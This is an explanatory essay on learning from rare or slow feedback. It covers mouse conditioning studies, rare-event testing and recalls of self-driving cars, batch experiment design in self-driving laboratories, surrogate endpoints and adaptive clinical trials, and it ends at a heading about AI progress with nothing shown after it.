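The tone always came 1.25 seconds before the water, so a longer time between rewards also meant a larger ratio of that time to the delay between tone and water. In *Information, certainty, and learning*, Harris and Gallistel (2026) argue that this ratio controls how fast animals learn. They trained 14 groups of rats to expect food after a light came on, with average delays of 6 to 62 seconds and average times between rewards of 54 seconds to 70 minutes. Rats needed fewer trials to learn when the ratio was larger. After accounting for the ratio, Harris and Gallistel detected no effect of the time between rewards. They cite the mouse result as further support.

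The two accounts make different predictions when some tones go unrewarded. Harris and Gallistel's account predicts that leaving out half the rewards won't change how many rewards an animal needs, because the time between rewards and the total tone-to-water time per reward both double and their ratio stays the same. Burke's mice instead needed half as many rewards. However, Harris and Gallistel cite an earlier study in which leaving out two thirds of the rewards did not affect conditioning in rats, which fits their account.

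Harris and Gallistel's rats also needed more training time when rewards were rarer. Across all 14 groups, the number of trials fell roughly as the ratio to the power of 0.6 to 0.68, depending on the criterion for learning, whereas Burke's rule requires a power of 1. With powers of 0.6 to 0.68, making rewards ten times rarer cuts the number of trials only four- to fivefold, so training time more than doubles. One of the paper's published peer reviews also noted that a power near 0.6 does not support strict proportionality. Harris and Gallistel suspect that the shortfall is partly an artefact, because the rats did not know at first where the food would arrive. In a later experiment, rats took a median of 39 seconds to find their first pellet. Their explanation seems plausible, since Burke and colleagues started counting only when a mouse had promptly drunk its first drop.

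The animals may not need to look back. *Bridging Computation and Representation in Associative Learning* (Gershman, 2025) describes a learner that uses its prediction errors to correct its predictions, much as in older theories. It estimates how often rewards come during the tone and how often they come anyway, and it responds once the first rate exceeds the second by a fixed factor. A new animal does not know how often water appears unannounced, and only time without water can lower that estimate. For the standard case, in which every tone leads to a reward, Gershman derives a training time that depends on the delay between tone and reward but not on the number of rewards. If this is right, the mice needed about an hour and a half because they also had to learn that no water comes between tones.

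One of Burke's control groups seems to count against this explanation. Six mice had six trials a day, 60 seconds apart, and then stayed in the apparatus for another 55 minutes. They had as many rewards and as much uneventful time as the mice with 600-second gaps, but they learned about as slowly per trial as those with 60-second gaps. The result is also hard to reconcile with the ratio account if the animal calculates its background rate as rewards received divided by time in the chamber, as *Learning depends on the information conveyed by temporal relationships between events* defines it. Burke's own rule also needs the extra assumption that these mice judged the spacing by the typical gap and ignored the long one, because with the long wait included, they too received a reward every ten minutes on average.

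Alternatively, the brain may replay each reward during the gap, as a computer can retrain on stored experience while it waits. Burke and colleagues argue that the frequent unrewarded tones should have crowded out such replay, yet the mice that heard them learned just as quickly. They accept that the brain could carry out retrospective learning through replay that favours rewarded experiences.

Researchers also disagree about whether dopamine supports learning forwards, from cues to the rewards they predict (the prediction-error account), or backwards, from rewards to the cues that preceded them. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* (2026) discusses an experiment by Qian and colleagues, in which unannounced rewards weakened a learned association more than rewards announced by a second cue. Qian and colleagues took this as evidence for forward prediction. The paper responds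 that the animals may have treated the two cues as alike, so that a reward after either one maintained the association. *Phasic dopamine drives conditioned responding beyond its role in learning* (2026) supports the prediction-error account and suggests that dopamine may also drive licking directly. If so, early licking would be an imperfect measure of what a mouse has learned.

### What could a machine borrow?

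Namboodiri plans to investigate whether the rule could help AI learn faster. He told UCSF (2026), his team's university, that a model that borrowed from it "could potentially learn more quickly from fewer experiences". As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a learning algorithm built on the rule. The closest is the temporal-difference model with the rule added by hand. Burke and colleagues fitted that model to the behaviour of mice and did not try it on any machine-learning task.

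The data support the claim that animals learn from fewer experiences when rewards are rarer, but not that they learn more quickly. Making rewards ten times rarer divided both the number of interactions (N) and the number of interactions per unit of time (ρ) by ten, so the elapsed time, N / ρ, did not change. Needing fewer interactions would help a developer whose trials are expensive or destructive, such as one whose robot breaks a cup with every failed grasp, but not one whose main problem is waiting.

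A machine that followed the rule exactly would therefore learn no faster per hour. To learn faster, it would have to break the rule and learn as much from each reward when rewards came a minute apart as the mice did when they came ten minutes apart. It could then learn in about nine minutes that the tone predicts water. Programmers can already try this, because they choose how much a program learns from each experience. But larger updates shorten the program's memory. With the settings that best fit the mice, the retrospective model's estimates depend mainly on about the last 83 minutes. With the larger updates and rewards a minute apart, they would depend mainly on about the last nine minutes. This does no harm when water follows every tone, but when outcomes vary by chance, a short run of luck would mislead the program.

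The mice also had an unusually easy task. Every tone and every drop of water was the same, whereas two near-collisions on a road may have little in common. Burke and colleagues suspect that repetition still matters for skills that require fine distinctions, such as telling a 440-hertz tone from a 444-hertz one. Spacing the rewards up to ten minutes apart did not detectably increase the time the mice needed to learn, but spacing them an hour apart did, and many events that matter for a self-driving car are much further apart than that.

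## Can a system learn about rare events without living through the common ones?

A system can learn about a rare event without living through all the common ones, but only if it has some information about where the event is likely to occur. Warning signs, other people's experience or a good simulator can supply that information. Without it, even the most sophisticated learner takes as long to find its first example as one that chooses at random.

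### Waiting for the first example

Suppose an event happens with probability p in each trial, and nothing indicates beforehand which trials will contain it. A learner then needs 1/p trials on average to see it once. If the event has a one in 10,000 chance, the average is 10,000 trials. But there is a 37% chance that the learner won't see the event in its first 10,000 trials, and it needs about 30,000 for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

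The lethal band of acidity in the seedling problem has this difficulty. Dasgupta, in *Coarse sample complexity bounds for active learning*, divides a line into 1/ε separate intervals, each containing a fraction ε of all cases, and supposes that the event occupies at most one of them. A measurement in one interval reveals nothing about the others. If the band covers a thousandth of all soils, the learner has to test about 500 of the 1,000 intervals, in any order, to have an even chance of finding it.

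Balcan, Hanneke and Wortman argue in *The True Sample Complexity of Active Learning* that this result makes active learning look worse than it is, because a learner that has hit the band needs few more tests to improve its accuracy. They are right about that, but if the band is one thousandth of the scale wide, the learner would need about 1,000 tests to find it and only about 40 more to locate both edges to within a millionth of the scale. Almost all the tests are spent finding the band, and active learning does not reduce that number.

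In one of their examples, there is no band. A learner that starts with that assumption is correct before it runs any tests, but it needs about 1/ε tests to show this. Similarly, a developer who hopes a self-driving car has no fatal flaw may be right, but would need many tests to show it.

### Warning signs and other people's experience

Dasgupta also describes a way around the limit. Suppose the pool also contains a few cases that the same unknown rule divides in half instead of cutting off a sliver. Binary search on these cases shows roughly where the sliver must be, and a second search there locates it more exactly. The number of measurements again grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε. However, if the helpful cases make up a fraction τ of the pool, the learner has to look through about 1/τ cases to find one, which can be an enormous number.

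For example, seedlings might grow badly in soils close to the lethal band. If a fifth of soil samples stunted them, the learner would see a stunted seedling after about five tests and could then move towards soils where the stunting was worse.

Near misses can serve the same purpose in driving. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) scores each simulated drive on a continuous measure of safety, the shortest time to collision, instead of recording only whether the car crashed. A drive that came within half a second of a crash is then more informative than an uneventful one, although both ended safely. This works only to the extent that near misses and crashes have the same causes. A car that brakes too late will probably have many near misses before it hits anything, but a car that fails to recognise an overturned lorry may have none before it hits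 one.

A system may also be able to learn about a rare event from other people's experience of it. Americans drive nearly 3 trillion miles a year, according to *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND. An event that happens once in 100 million miles therefore happens about 30,000 times a year, and some of these events are recorded in police reports or on video. Developers also already know what a row of cones means, so a car doesn't have to enter closed lanes to learn it.

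### Making the event happen more often

In a simulator, developers can make dangerous situations as common as they like. The problem is that a car that crashes often in such a simulator may still be very safe on ordinary roads. *Importance sampling* corrects for this by giving each simulated trip a weight, its true probability divided by its probability in the simulator:

**crash rate ≈ (1 / n) × Σ crashᵢ × P(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)**

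Here n is the number of simulated trips, and crashᵢ is 1 if trip i ended in a crash and 0 otherwise. P(xᵢ) is the probability of trip i's events in real traffic, and q(xᵢ) is their probability in the simulator.

Suppose another driver cuts in dangerously on one trip in 10,000, and the car crashes in 1% of these cases and never otherwise. The true rate is one crash per million trips, so ordinary simulation would need about 100 million trips to produce 100 crashes. If developers make the cut-in happen on half of all trips, they need only 20,000 trips, a five-thousandth as many, to get 10,000 cut-ins and about 100 crashes. To correct for the extra cut-ins, each crash gets a weight of 0.0001 / 0.5 = 0.0002. The weighted total is 100 × 0.0002 = 0.02, and dividing by 20,000 trips gives the true rate of one crash per million.

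The weights are only as accurate as P. If real drivers cut in on one trip in 1,000, ten times as often as the developers think, this hazard causes ten crashes per million trips, but the simulation still gives an estimate of one. Running it longer makes the estimate more precise but doesn't correct it. If all other hazards together cause four crashes per million trips, the developers will estimate a total of five when the true total is 14. Events left out of the simulator add nothing to the estimate, however dangerous they are.

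Getting an event's frequency wrong matters less for training than for estimating risk. A car that practises a million simulated cut-ins can learn to handle them even if the developers' estimate of how often they happen is off by a factor of ten. But the simulated drivers must cut in the way real ones do, or the car will learn the wrong response.

The frequency of rare events is hard to estimate because available driving data often contain only typical behaviour, as Sarkar and Czarnecki (2019) point out in *A behavior driven approach for sampling rare event situations for autonomous vehicles*. They used a theory of how people make reasonable but imperfect decisions in traffic to estimate the probability of rare events and to generate new situations, so their estimates depend on that theory. The alternative is to observe the event. Three sightings are enough to estimate its frequency to within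 about a factor of five with 95% confidence. But if the event has probability p per trial, three sightings take about 3/p trials, so somebody still has to collect a great deal of ordinary experience.

### 275 million miles without a death

Kalra and Paddock worked out how far self-driving cars would have to drive without killing anyone to show that they were at least as safe as human drivers. In 2013, American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, a rate F of 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ per mile. Cars with exactly this rate would complete n miles without a death with probability (1 − F)ⁿ. To claim a lower rate with confidence C, the developer needs enough miles to bring this probability down to 1 − C:

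**n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − F)**

With C = 0.95, the formula gives −3.00 / (−1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or about 275 million miles. The same calculation gave 3,000 seedlings for a much more common event. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

The figure is a minimum because it assumes no deaths. By the same method, one death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Estimating a death rate near the human one to within 20% would require about 8.8 billion miles, over which about 96 people would die, and the same hundred cars would need 400 years to drive that far. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so about 4 million miles without an injury would show that the cars injure people no more often than human drivers do. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) raised the possibility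 that nobody can measure the safety of these cars accurately until a great many of them are already on the road.

### Leaving out the uneventful moments

Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, blame the slow progress of self-driving cars on the rarity of dangerous events combined with the huge variety of traffic situations. They see the same problem in aerospace and in the diagnosis of rare diseases. Feng, Sun and colleagues try to overcome it in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023). They use importance sampling, with a neural network that learns which dangers to create.

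The network controls the traffic around the car under test and has to learn when a nearby vehicle should make a dangerous move. Its training also has a rarity problem, because almost every moment of simulated driving is harmless and teaches the network nothing about crashes. *Dense reinforcement learning* removes the harmless moments from the training record and joins up the rest. It keeps a moment if a rough calculation indicates that a crash could follow within about a second.

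In a first experiment, the network controlled the eight vehicles nearest the test car and earned a reward whenever that car crashed. The method discarded 80.5% of the drives entirely and 99.3% of all moments. A network trained on the full record made no progress, while one trained on the remaining 0.7% of moments learned to cause crashes. Data pruning usually saves only computation, but here the network needed it to learn. The method worked because the researchers could calculate which moments were potentially dangerous before they had seen many crashes. The simulator still had to generate the discarded moments, but that took only computing time.

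In the safety tests, the surrounding vehicles usually drove normally, but one of them occasionally made a dangerous move, with a probability the network had learned. On a simulated two-lane highway, this raised the crash rate from 0.16 to 3,200 per million tests, a factor of about 20,000. The number of tests needed to estimate the true crash rate to within 30% fell by a smaller factor, about 2,100, because some staged crashes are weighted much more heavily than others. The estimate therefore needed roughly 290 staged crashes to be as precise as one based on 30 crashes in normal traffic.

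| Setting | Tests in normal traffic | Tests with dangerous moves | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated highway, two lanes, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
| Simulated highway, three lanes, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |
| Simulated roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 |
| Real car on a highway test track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 |
| Real car on an urban test track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 |

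In the last two rows, a real car drove on an empty track while its software treated simulated vehicles as real. The claim that the method makes testing up to 100,000 times faster is based on these rows, which deserve more caution than the others. On the two-lane highway, Feng and colleagues checked their answer against 234 million simulated tests in normal traffic. No real car could have driven the track 25 million times, so the track comparison rests on a calculation. With only 117 or 156 tests, a type of crash that is more common in normal traffic than in the staged version could also have been missed, and the estimate would still have looked settled.

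Feng and colleagues call their estimates unbiased, meaning they match, on average, the estimates from their own simulation of normal traffic. They built that simulation from recordings of real driving. It includes moving vehicles and the shape of the road but leaves out weather and temporary changes such as roadworks, which they suggest adding by collecting more data. They used the method only to measure how safe a car is, and left training a safer one for later work.

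In 2022, Eli Bronstein and colleagues at Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, built a model that predicts how difficult a recorded driving situation is, and used it to favour hard situations when training a driving program. With a tenth of the data, the program had 15% fewer collisions in simulation than one trained on all of it. This improved the driving and reduced computation, but it did not reduce the amount of real driving, because Waymo's cars had already driven all the miles.

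Waymo has since begun to generate situations that its cars never recorded. In February 2026 it announced a simulator that can produce scenes such as a tornado or an elephant in the road. The simulator is based on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model trained on a wide range of videos, so it draws on experience from outside the fleet, which is one of the few ways to get past the 1/p limit. But a video of a tornado can't be used to estimate how often a car will encounter one, and a scene can look right even if the simulated traffic reacts in ways that real drivers would not.

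### Closed lanes

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, almost exactly the distance that Kalra and Paddock had calculated. Waymo calculates that its cars had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths (about three instead of 58). An independent study of roughly 50 million miles, reported in TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, also found a large reduction.

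This is strong evidence, but not quite the proof Kalra and Paddock had in mind. Waymo combines deaths with serious injuries, which are more common and so give a clear result sooner, and its comparison covers only surface streets. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, also said in an interview for Sataua's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) that Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, which means much of the record may come from versions that no longer drive.

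The averages also hid a weakness on freeways. Waymo began carrying passengers on California's freeways in November 2025. It paused freeway rides the following May after several cars had entered construction zones, made corrections, and gradually resumed the rides from late July. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* describes cars driving past signs that marked a ramp as closed. Recall documents cited by Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* list eight more incidents in closed lanes between October 1 and November 6, and another three on November 9.

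On November 11, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, and the company then stopped driverless freeway rides nationwide. It recalled all 4,488 of its cars, but at the end of November its only remedy was to keep them off freeways. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in these incidents, so they would not have shown up in its injury statistics.

It is unclear how many kinds of closure Waymo had simulated beforehand. Feng and colleagues left out roadworks, among other temporary changes, so a simulation like theirs would not have exposed the problem. But by the autumn, Waymo had known about it for months. The 1/p limit applies to discovering a rare event, but the difficulty here was correcting the car's behaviour and confirming that the correction worked.

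Because incidents are rare, a correction is slow to confirm in normal service, just as the problem is slow to discover. Waymo gives more than half a million rides a week, so eleven incidents in 40 days amount to roughly one per 260,000 rides, including rides that never used a freeway. If the incidents were independent, showing with 95% confidence that a new version had cut the rate tenfold would take nearly 8 million rides without another incident, or about 15 weeks of normal service. If that version failed, Waymo would have to start again.

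Staging closures on a test track would be much faster, since a crew could set up several a night. The tests would have to include enough different arrangements of cones, signs and lorries, because a correction that works on the staged cases can still fail on the road. Something like this may have happened with school buses. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), federal investigators are examining whether a software update from late 2025 failed to stop Waymo's cars from passing buses with flashing red lights. Most of the violations happened after the company said it had deployed the fix.

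## Does selection help when each answer takes months to arrive?

Selection helps when each answer takes months if the learner chooses trials in two or three large rounds. Choosing each trial based on the previous result requires the fewest trials, but it can also take the longest because each choice must wait months for an answer. In the best-documented cases, most of the time saved came from ending each test early, which works only if the early result predicts the final one well.

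### Ten dishes in ten months

Suppose the laboratory wants to find the lowest dose of a drug that kills a culture of tumour cells. There are 1,000 possible doses, and the technicians already know that the highest one works. Each dish shows only whether its dose was enough, and the answer takes a month.

If the technicians test m evenly spaced doses in a round, they divide the remaining range into m + 1 parts, and the results show which part contains the answer. To find the dose in r rounds, they need:

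**(m + 1)^r ≥ 1,000**

A single round requires 999 dishes. Two rounds require 31 dishes each, because 32² is 1,024, and three rounds require nine each, because 10³ is 1,000. Testing one dish at a time requires ten rounds, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Ignoring setup time, the ten-dish plan takes ten months and the 999-dish plan takes one.

The formula for elapsed time, T ≈ r × L + N / ρ, includes set-up time. The table shows its results for a latency of one month and three set-up speeds.

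| Rounds | Dishes per round | Total dishes | Months, at 2,000 dishes a month | Months, at 100 a month | Months, at 10 a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 999 | 999 | 1.5 | 11.0 | 100.9 |
| 2 | 31 | 62 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 8.2 |
| 3 | 9 | 27 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 5.7 |
| 5 | 3 | 15 | 5.0 | 5.2 | 6.5 |
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 10.0 | 10.1 | 11.0 |

Of these plans, the single round is fastest if the laboratory can set up more than 937 dishes a month. Two rounds are fastest between 35 and 937 dishes a month, three between 6 and 35, and five between 1 and 6. Testing one dish at a time is fastest only below one dish a month, though it could still be the right choice at higher rates if each trial were very expensive.

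The second round brings most of the benefit. It adds one month of waiting and saves 937 dishes, whereas going from two rounds to ten adds another eight months and saves only 52 more.

In *Active Learning Polynomial Threshold Functions*, Ben-Eliezer, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) proved that a similar tradeoff holds for rules with several cut-offs, such as the lethal band of acidity. Ordinary active learning handles these rules badly, so the learner needs an extra kind of answer, such as whether a patient is recovering or getting sicker. With these answers, it can classify n cases in about five rounds, using a number of questions that grows only with the square root of n.

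### How many rounds are enough?

A few rounds also capture much of the gain in some harder problems. Haghtalab, Montasser and Qiao (2025), in *Sample-Adaptivity Tradeoff in On-Demand Sampling*, studied a learner that wants one rule that works well for all of k sources of data, such as k hospitals with different patients. If a perfect rule exists, a learner with r rounds needs roughly this many measured outcomes:

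**N ≈ d × k^Θ(1/r) / ε**

Here d measures how flexible the candidate rules are, and ε is the error the learner may make at the worst hospital. Θ(1/r) is an exponent that shrinks in proportion to 1/r, so the number of hospitals matters less with each additional round. With 100 hospitals, d = 50 and ε = 0.01, the learner needs 500,000 outcomes in one round or 60,000 in total over three, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The minimum is about 15,000, which takes about log k rounds to reach, or perhaps five to seven here.

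A simplified version of the case in Haghtalab and colleagues' proof shows how extra rounds reduce the number of patients measured. Of the 100 hospitals, 89 need only 10 patients each, ten need 100, and one needs 1,000, but nobody knows which is which. With one round, a learner has to measure 1,000 patients at every hospital, for a total of 100,000. With two rounds, the best it can do is measure 100 at every hospital and then 1,000 at the one where that was not enough, for a total of 11,000. With three, it can measure 10 at every hospital, then 100 at each of the 11 that need more, and finally 1,000 at the last, for a total of 3,100.

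The result is less encouraging when noise means that no rule is perfect. Haghtalab and colleagues' method then needs about √k rounds for k hospitals to keep the number of outcomes as small as possible, or roughly ten rounds for 100 hospitals before logarithmic factors. They also show that using far fewer rounds would require new techniques.

Clinical trials raise the same problem in another form. Tuynman and Degenne (2025), in *The Batch Complexity of Bandit Pure Exploration*, had in mind treatments whose effects take months to appear. They analysed *bandit problems*, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among several options with uncertain results, here to find the best one. They proved that any method that uses close to the minimum number of measurements must also use a certain number of batches. This number grows, apart from slowly changing factors, with:

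**ln(T\* / T_min)**

T\* is the difficulty of the actual problem, measured by how many samples it requires, and T_min is the difficulty of the easiest problem on which the method must still be efficient.

The learner needs several batches because it doesn't know in advance how large a trial it needs. Suppose the best treatment is better than the next by between 1 and 20 percentage points. Detecting a 1-point difference takes about 400 times as many patients as detecting a 20-point difference. Researchers could start with a trial just large enough to detect a 20-point difference and make each new batch four times as large until the answer is clear, which would take at most six batches. If each batch took a year, they might wait six years for an answer that a single very large trial would give in one. Prior knowledge helps here too, since Tuynman and Degenne's method needs at most five batches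 if the learner knows the difficulty in advance.

Peng and Yang (2026), in *Feedback Rounds and Query Costs in Sparse Product Pure Exploration*, worked out how quickly extra batches of measurements stop helping when each measurement combines the effects of several settings, as when a chemist changes several ingredients of a recipe at once. Each additional batch replaces one factor in the number of measurements needed by its logarithm, until that factor reaches a minimum. In a problem where at most 256 components matter, the factor is about 6.5 with one batch, 1.9 with two and 1 with three or more. The theory leaves out constants, which can still matter. In 1,200 simulated problems where up to 64 components mattered and the number of measurements was fixed, a learner with four batches succeeded 1,070 times and one with two batches succeeded 779 times.

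### Laboratories that choose their own experiments

In a *self-driving laboratory*, software chooses the experiments and robots carry them out. The software usually relies on *Bayesian optimization*, which fits a model to the results so far and then picks conditions that look either promising or very uncertain. Adesiji, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking self-driving labs*, reviewed how much this helps. They use two measures:

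**acceleration factor = n_ref / n_AL**

**enhancement factor = y_AL / y_ref**

The acceleration factor compares how many experiments the software (n_AL) and a reference strategy (n_ref), usually random choice, need to reach the same result. The enhancement factor compares their best results (y_AL and y_ref) after the same number of experiments. If, after 100 dishes, the software's best compound kills 72% of tumour cells and the best randomly chosen one kills 60%, the enhancement factor is 1.2.

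In the published benchmarks, the median acceleration factor was 6, and the range was 1.3 to 100. The factor is based on the number of experiments, not days, so a sixfold acceleration means one sixth as many experiments, however long each one takes.

The difference matters for the laboratory with 600 dishes, which sets up 100 a week and waits four weeks for results. If it chose all 600 compounds at random, it could test them in a single round and finish in 10 weeks. With a sixfold acceleration it would need only 100 dishes, but testing them in three rounds would take 13 weeks. Two rounds would take nine weeks, and choosing the compounds one at a time would take nearly eight years.

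The sixfold figure probably also overstates the software's advantage. Most of the benchmarks, including the one with a factor of 100, were simulated searches through tables of completed experiments. People choose experiments better than random selection does, and the factor of 1.3 comes from a comparison with human experts, who needed 13 or 14 trials to find the best temperature for a synthesis, while the software needed ten. The software did better on a harder problem, in which 50 chemists tried to improve the yield of a reaction with ten adjustable conditions. The chemists were ahead after five experiments, but the software had passed their average by the fifteenth and eventually found the best conditions, which none of the chemists did. Adesiji and colleagues add that benchmarks often leave out the experiments needed to set up the search, which can take substantial work.

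Testing in small batches worsens the search only modestly. Zhukov, Shaburova and Antonets (2026), in *tidyHEBO*, tested a Bayesian optimizer on simulated scientific problems. Their score adds up how far the best result so far falls short throughout the search. Compared with running one experiment at a time, batches of up to 2, 4, 8 and 16 experiments worsened the median score by 9%, 10%, 25% and 34%, respectively. Batches of four could therefore eliminate up to three quarters of the waiting while worsening the score by about 10%.

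*Batch Bayesian optimization of attosecond betatron pulses from laser wakefield acceleration* (2026) also measured the time taken, in a search for better X-ray pulses using computer simulations. Searches that ran four or eight simulations per round reached a result in their second round that a search running one at a time took seven more rounds to match. Each round took about four to six hours regardless of batch size, so batching saved more than a day, but it did not reduce the number of simulations needed.

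A laboratory can also avoid rounds by choosing new experiments whenever old ones finish. *Bayesian Optimization for Self-Driving Materials Laboratories* (2026) describes such *asynchronous* methods, which are useful when some tests take much longer than others. If the laboratory set up 100 dishes every week without pausing, the first results would arrive after about four weeks, in time to guide the last 200 of its 600 choices. The whole project would take 10 weeks, the same as with random choice. If results took six weeks or more, however, the technicians would set up every dish before the first result arrived.

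### Six months for six rounds

One of the largest recent searches combined OpenAI's GPT-5 with an automated laboratory run by the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks to lower the cost of making a protein in a mixture of cell extract, DNA and other ingredients. Smith, Wong and colleagues, in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, report that the system tested 29,527 mixtures in six rounds and cut the cost by 40%, from $698 to $422 per gram.

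The six rounds took six months, although six reactions of about 20 hours each, run one after another, would take only five days. The robots had to process 480 plates of samples, and between rounds people bought new ingredients, changed the DNA and improved the cell extract. Much of the delay therefore came from equipment and organisation, so money could shorten it, unlike the time a cell takes to grow. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026), once GPT-5 could search the web and read the relevant papers, the system took three rounds and two months to beat the previous best recipe. But the DNA and extract improved at about the same time, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from better choices.

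*The convergent laboratory* (2026) reports a five-week search for catalysts that turn carbon dioxide into propylene, a raw material for plastics. A conventional search would have taken an estimated 60 weeks, but nobody ran one. Software and human experts chose the catalysts together, and the equipment could test 30 of them in two hours. The estimated twelvefold speed-up therefore includes the effects of both better choices and faster testing.

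### Ending a test early

Battery research shows more clearly how much time each improvement saves. In *Closed-loop optimization of fast-charging protocols for batteries with machine learning*, Attia, Grover and colleagues (2020) searched 224 ten-minute charging methods for the ones that would make a battery last longest. Charging and discharging a battery until it wears out takes about 40 days. With room for 48 batteries at a time, testing every method three times would have taken 14 batches, or 560 days, but the researchers finished their search in 16 days.

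Researchers stopped each battery test after 100 cycles, which took four days, and used a model to predict when the battery would have worn out. Software then chose the next 48 tests. Shortening each batch from 40 days to four cut testing time by a factor of 10, and reducing the number of batches from 14 to four cut it by another factor of 3.5. Selection accounts for only part of that 3.5, because the 14-batch baseline wastefully tests everything three times. In a smaller comparison, random choice with early prediction worked about as well as guided choice at first and fell behind only later. In simulations, selection helped most when the laboratory could run few tests in parallel.

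Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Discovery Learning accelerates battery design evaluation*, estimated the lifetimes of 123 large batteries of eight new types. An active learner chose about half of the batteries to build and run for 50 cycles, and the software predicted the lifetimes of the rest from how people would charge and use them. The researchers calculate that the usual tests would take 1,333 days and their method 33. Testing half as many batteries can explain at most a twofold saving, so most of the fortyfold speed-up came from stopping the tests early. The predictions were off by 7.2% on average, which is accurate enough to reject a poor design but not to choose between two designs that differ by 3%.

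Both methods relied on data from batteries that had already worn out. Attia and colleagues trained their model on 41 of them, and Zhang and colleagues used public records of smaller batteries. Someone has to wait for the full result at least once to learn which early signs predict it. If a new material fails in a new way after 500 cycles, a model trained on older batteries may not predict the failure from the first 50.

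Early signs are also useful within an experiment that has several steps. In *Multi-stage Bayesian optimisation for dynamic decision-making in self-driving labs*, Torresi and Friederich (2025) let the software use intermediate measurements to decide whether to continue with a sample. This found good solutions sooner than always waiting for the final measurement, over a wide range of scenarios. In the laboratory, technicians could examine the dishes after a week and discard the hopeless ones to free space for new compounds. A promising dish would still need its full four weeks.

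### Early signs that misled

In medicine, a *surrogate endpoint* is a measurement used in place of the outcome patients care about. The amount of HIV in a patient's blood is a successful example, since it falls within weeks if a treatment works, while AIDS can take years to develop.

The best-known failure of a surrogate involves extra heartbeats. People who have them after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly, so in the 1980s doctors prescribed drugs that suppressed them. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested two of these drugs, encainide and flecainide, in patients whose extra beats the drugs had already reduced. In 1991, Debra Echt and colleagues reported that after an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients taking the drugs had died, more than double the rate among patients taking a placebo (26 of 743).

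Selection can make a flawed surrogate more harmful. If the laboratory ranks 600 compounds by an early sign and keeps the best ten, it will tend to keep compounds that look better early on than they turn out to be. Attia and colleagues checked for this kind of error by testing nine charging methods until the batteries wore out. Their model had overestimated the lifetimes, probably because the batteries had been stored for different lengths of time, but it had ranked the methods fairly well. The check required full-length tests, so a laboratory that wants to be sure of its top choice still has to wait the full latency once.

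Quick automated readings cause similar trouble outside medicine. A 2023 paper in *Nature* reported that A-Lab, a self-driving laboratory in California, had made 43 new materials. *Nature* has since corrected the paper, and *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) argues that people should no longer describe the result as a settled discovery. Making a sample quickly does not help much if identifying it correctly takes longer.

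### Changing a trial while it runs

An *adaptive trial* has rules, fixed in advance, for changing the trial as results come in, such as dropping a treatment that is doing badly or assigning more patients to one that is doing well. RECOVERY, a British trial of COVID treatments, compared several drugs at once and counted deaths within 28 days. It began in March 2020 and by June had shown that dexamethasone, a steroid, saved the lives of some severely ill patients.

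Researchers can adapt a trial only if results arrive while patients are still joining. If a trial recruits everyone within a year and the outcome takes two years, the first result arrives too late to change any patient's assignment. Checking the data repeatedly also increases the risk of a false alarm. A researcher who tests at the usual 5% level after each fifth of the data has about a 14% chance of finding an effect that does not exist, so adaptive trials need stricter thresholds.

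A trial that adapts too quickly to early results can leave too little evidence to compare treatments. In 1985, Robert Bartlett and colleagues published a trial of a heart-lung machine for newborn babies with failing lungs, in which each success made the next baby more likely to receive the same treatment. Eleven babies received the new treatment and survived, and one received the standard treatment and died. With only one baby for comparison, the trial was inconclusive, and doctors ran further trials, including a British one with 185 babies that confirmed the benefit.

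Running every trial in parallel is the simplest way to avoid waiting, but a single mistake can then spoil them all. In the early plates of the protein experiment, repeated tests of the same mixture varied by more than 40%, and the staff had to change several ingredients to make the robots more accurate. If the system had tested all 29,527 mixtures in one round, every result would have been unreliable. Running a small pilot first guards against this, though it adds one wait.

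### Waiting that nobody can shorten

Testing a drug against ageing shows how far these methods can go. If the drug reduces the death rate by 10%, a standard formula gives about 2,800 as the number of deaths needed for an 80% chance of detecting the effect, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, in a trial split equally between the drug and a placebo. About 2% of 70-year-olds die each year, so a trial with 7,000 of them would take about 20 years, or somewhat less because their death rate rises with age. A trial with 70,000 would take about two years.

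A larger trial can therefore replace most of the waiting, but it then tests only whether the drug prevents deaths among people in their early seventies during the first two years of treatment. It cannot show whether the benefit lasts or whether harm appears after 15 years. Researchers have to wait 50 years to find out directly how a drug taken from the age of 30 affects survival at 80, no matter how many participants they recruit or how well they choose them. Studies in mice, which live for only two or three years, would be much faster, but a mouse's lifespan is itself a surrogate for a human one.

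## Would better selection speed up AI progress as a whole?

Better selection would speed up AI progress most in mathematics and software, where a computer can check an answer immediately, and much less in fields where checking takes months. How much slow feedback limits AI progress as a whole depends on whether learning methods developed in the fast fields also work in the slow ones. In 2026 this became a central point of dispute about how quickly AI will advance.

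### 200 million tokens against 100 trillion

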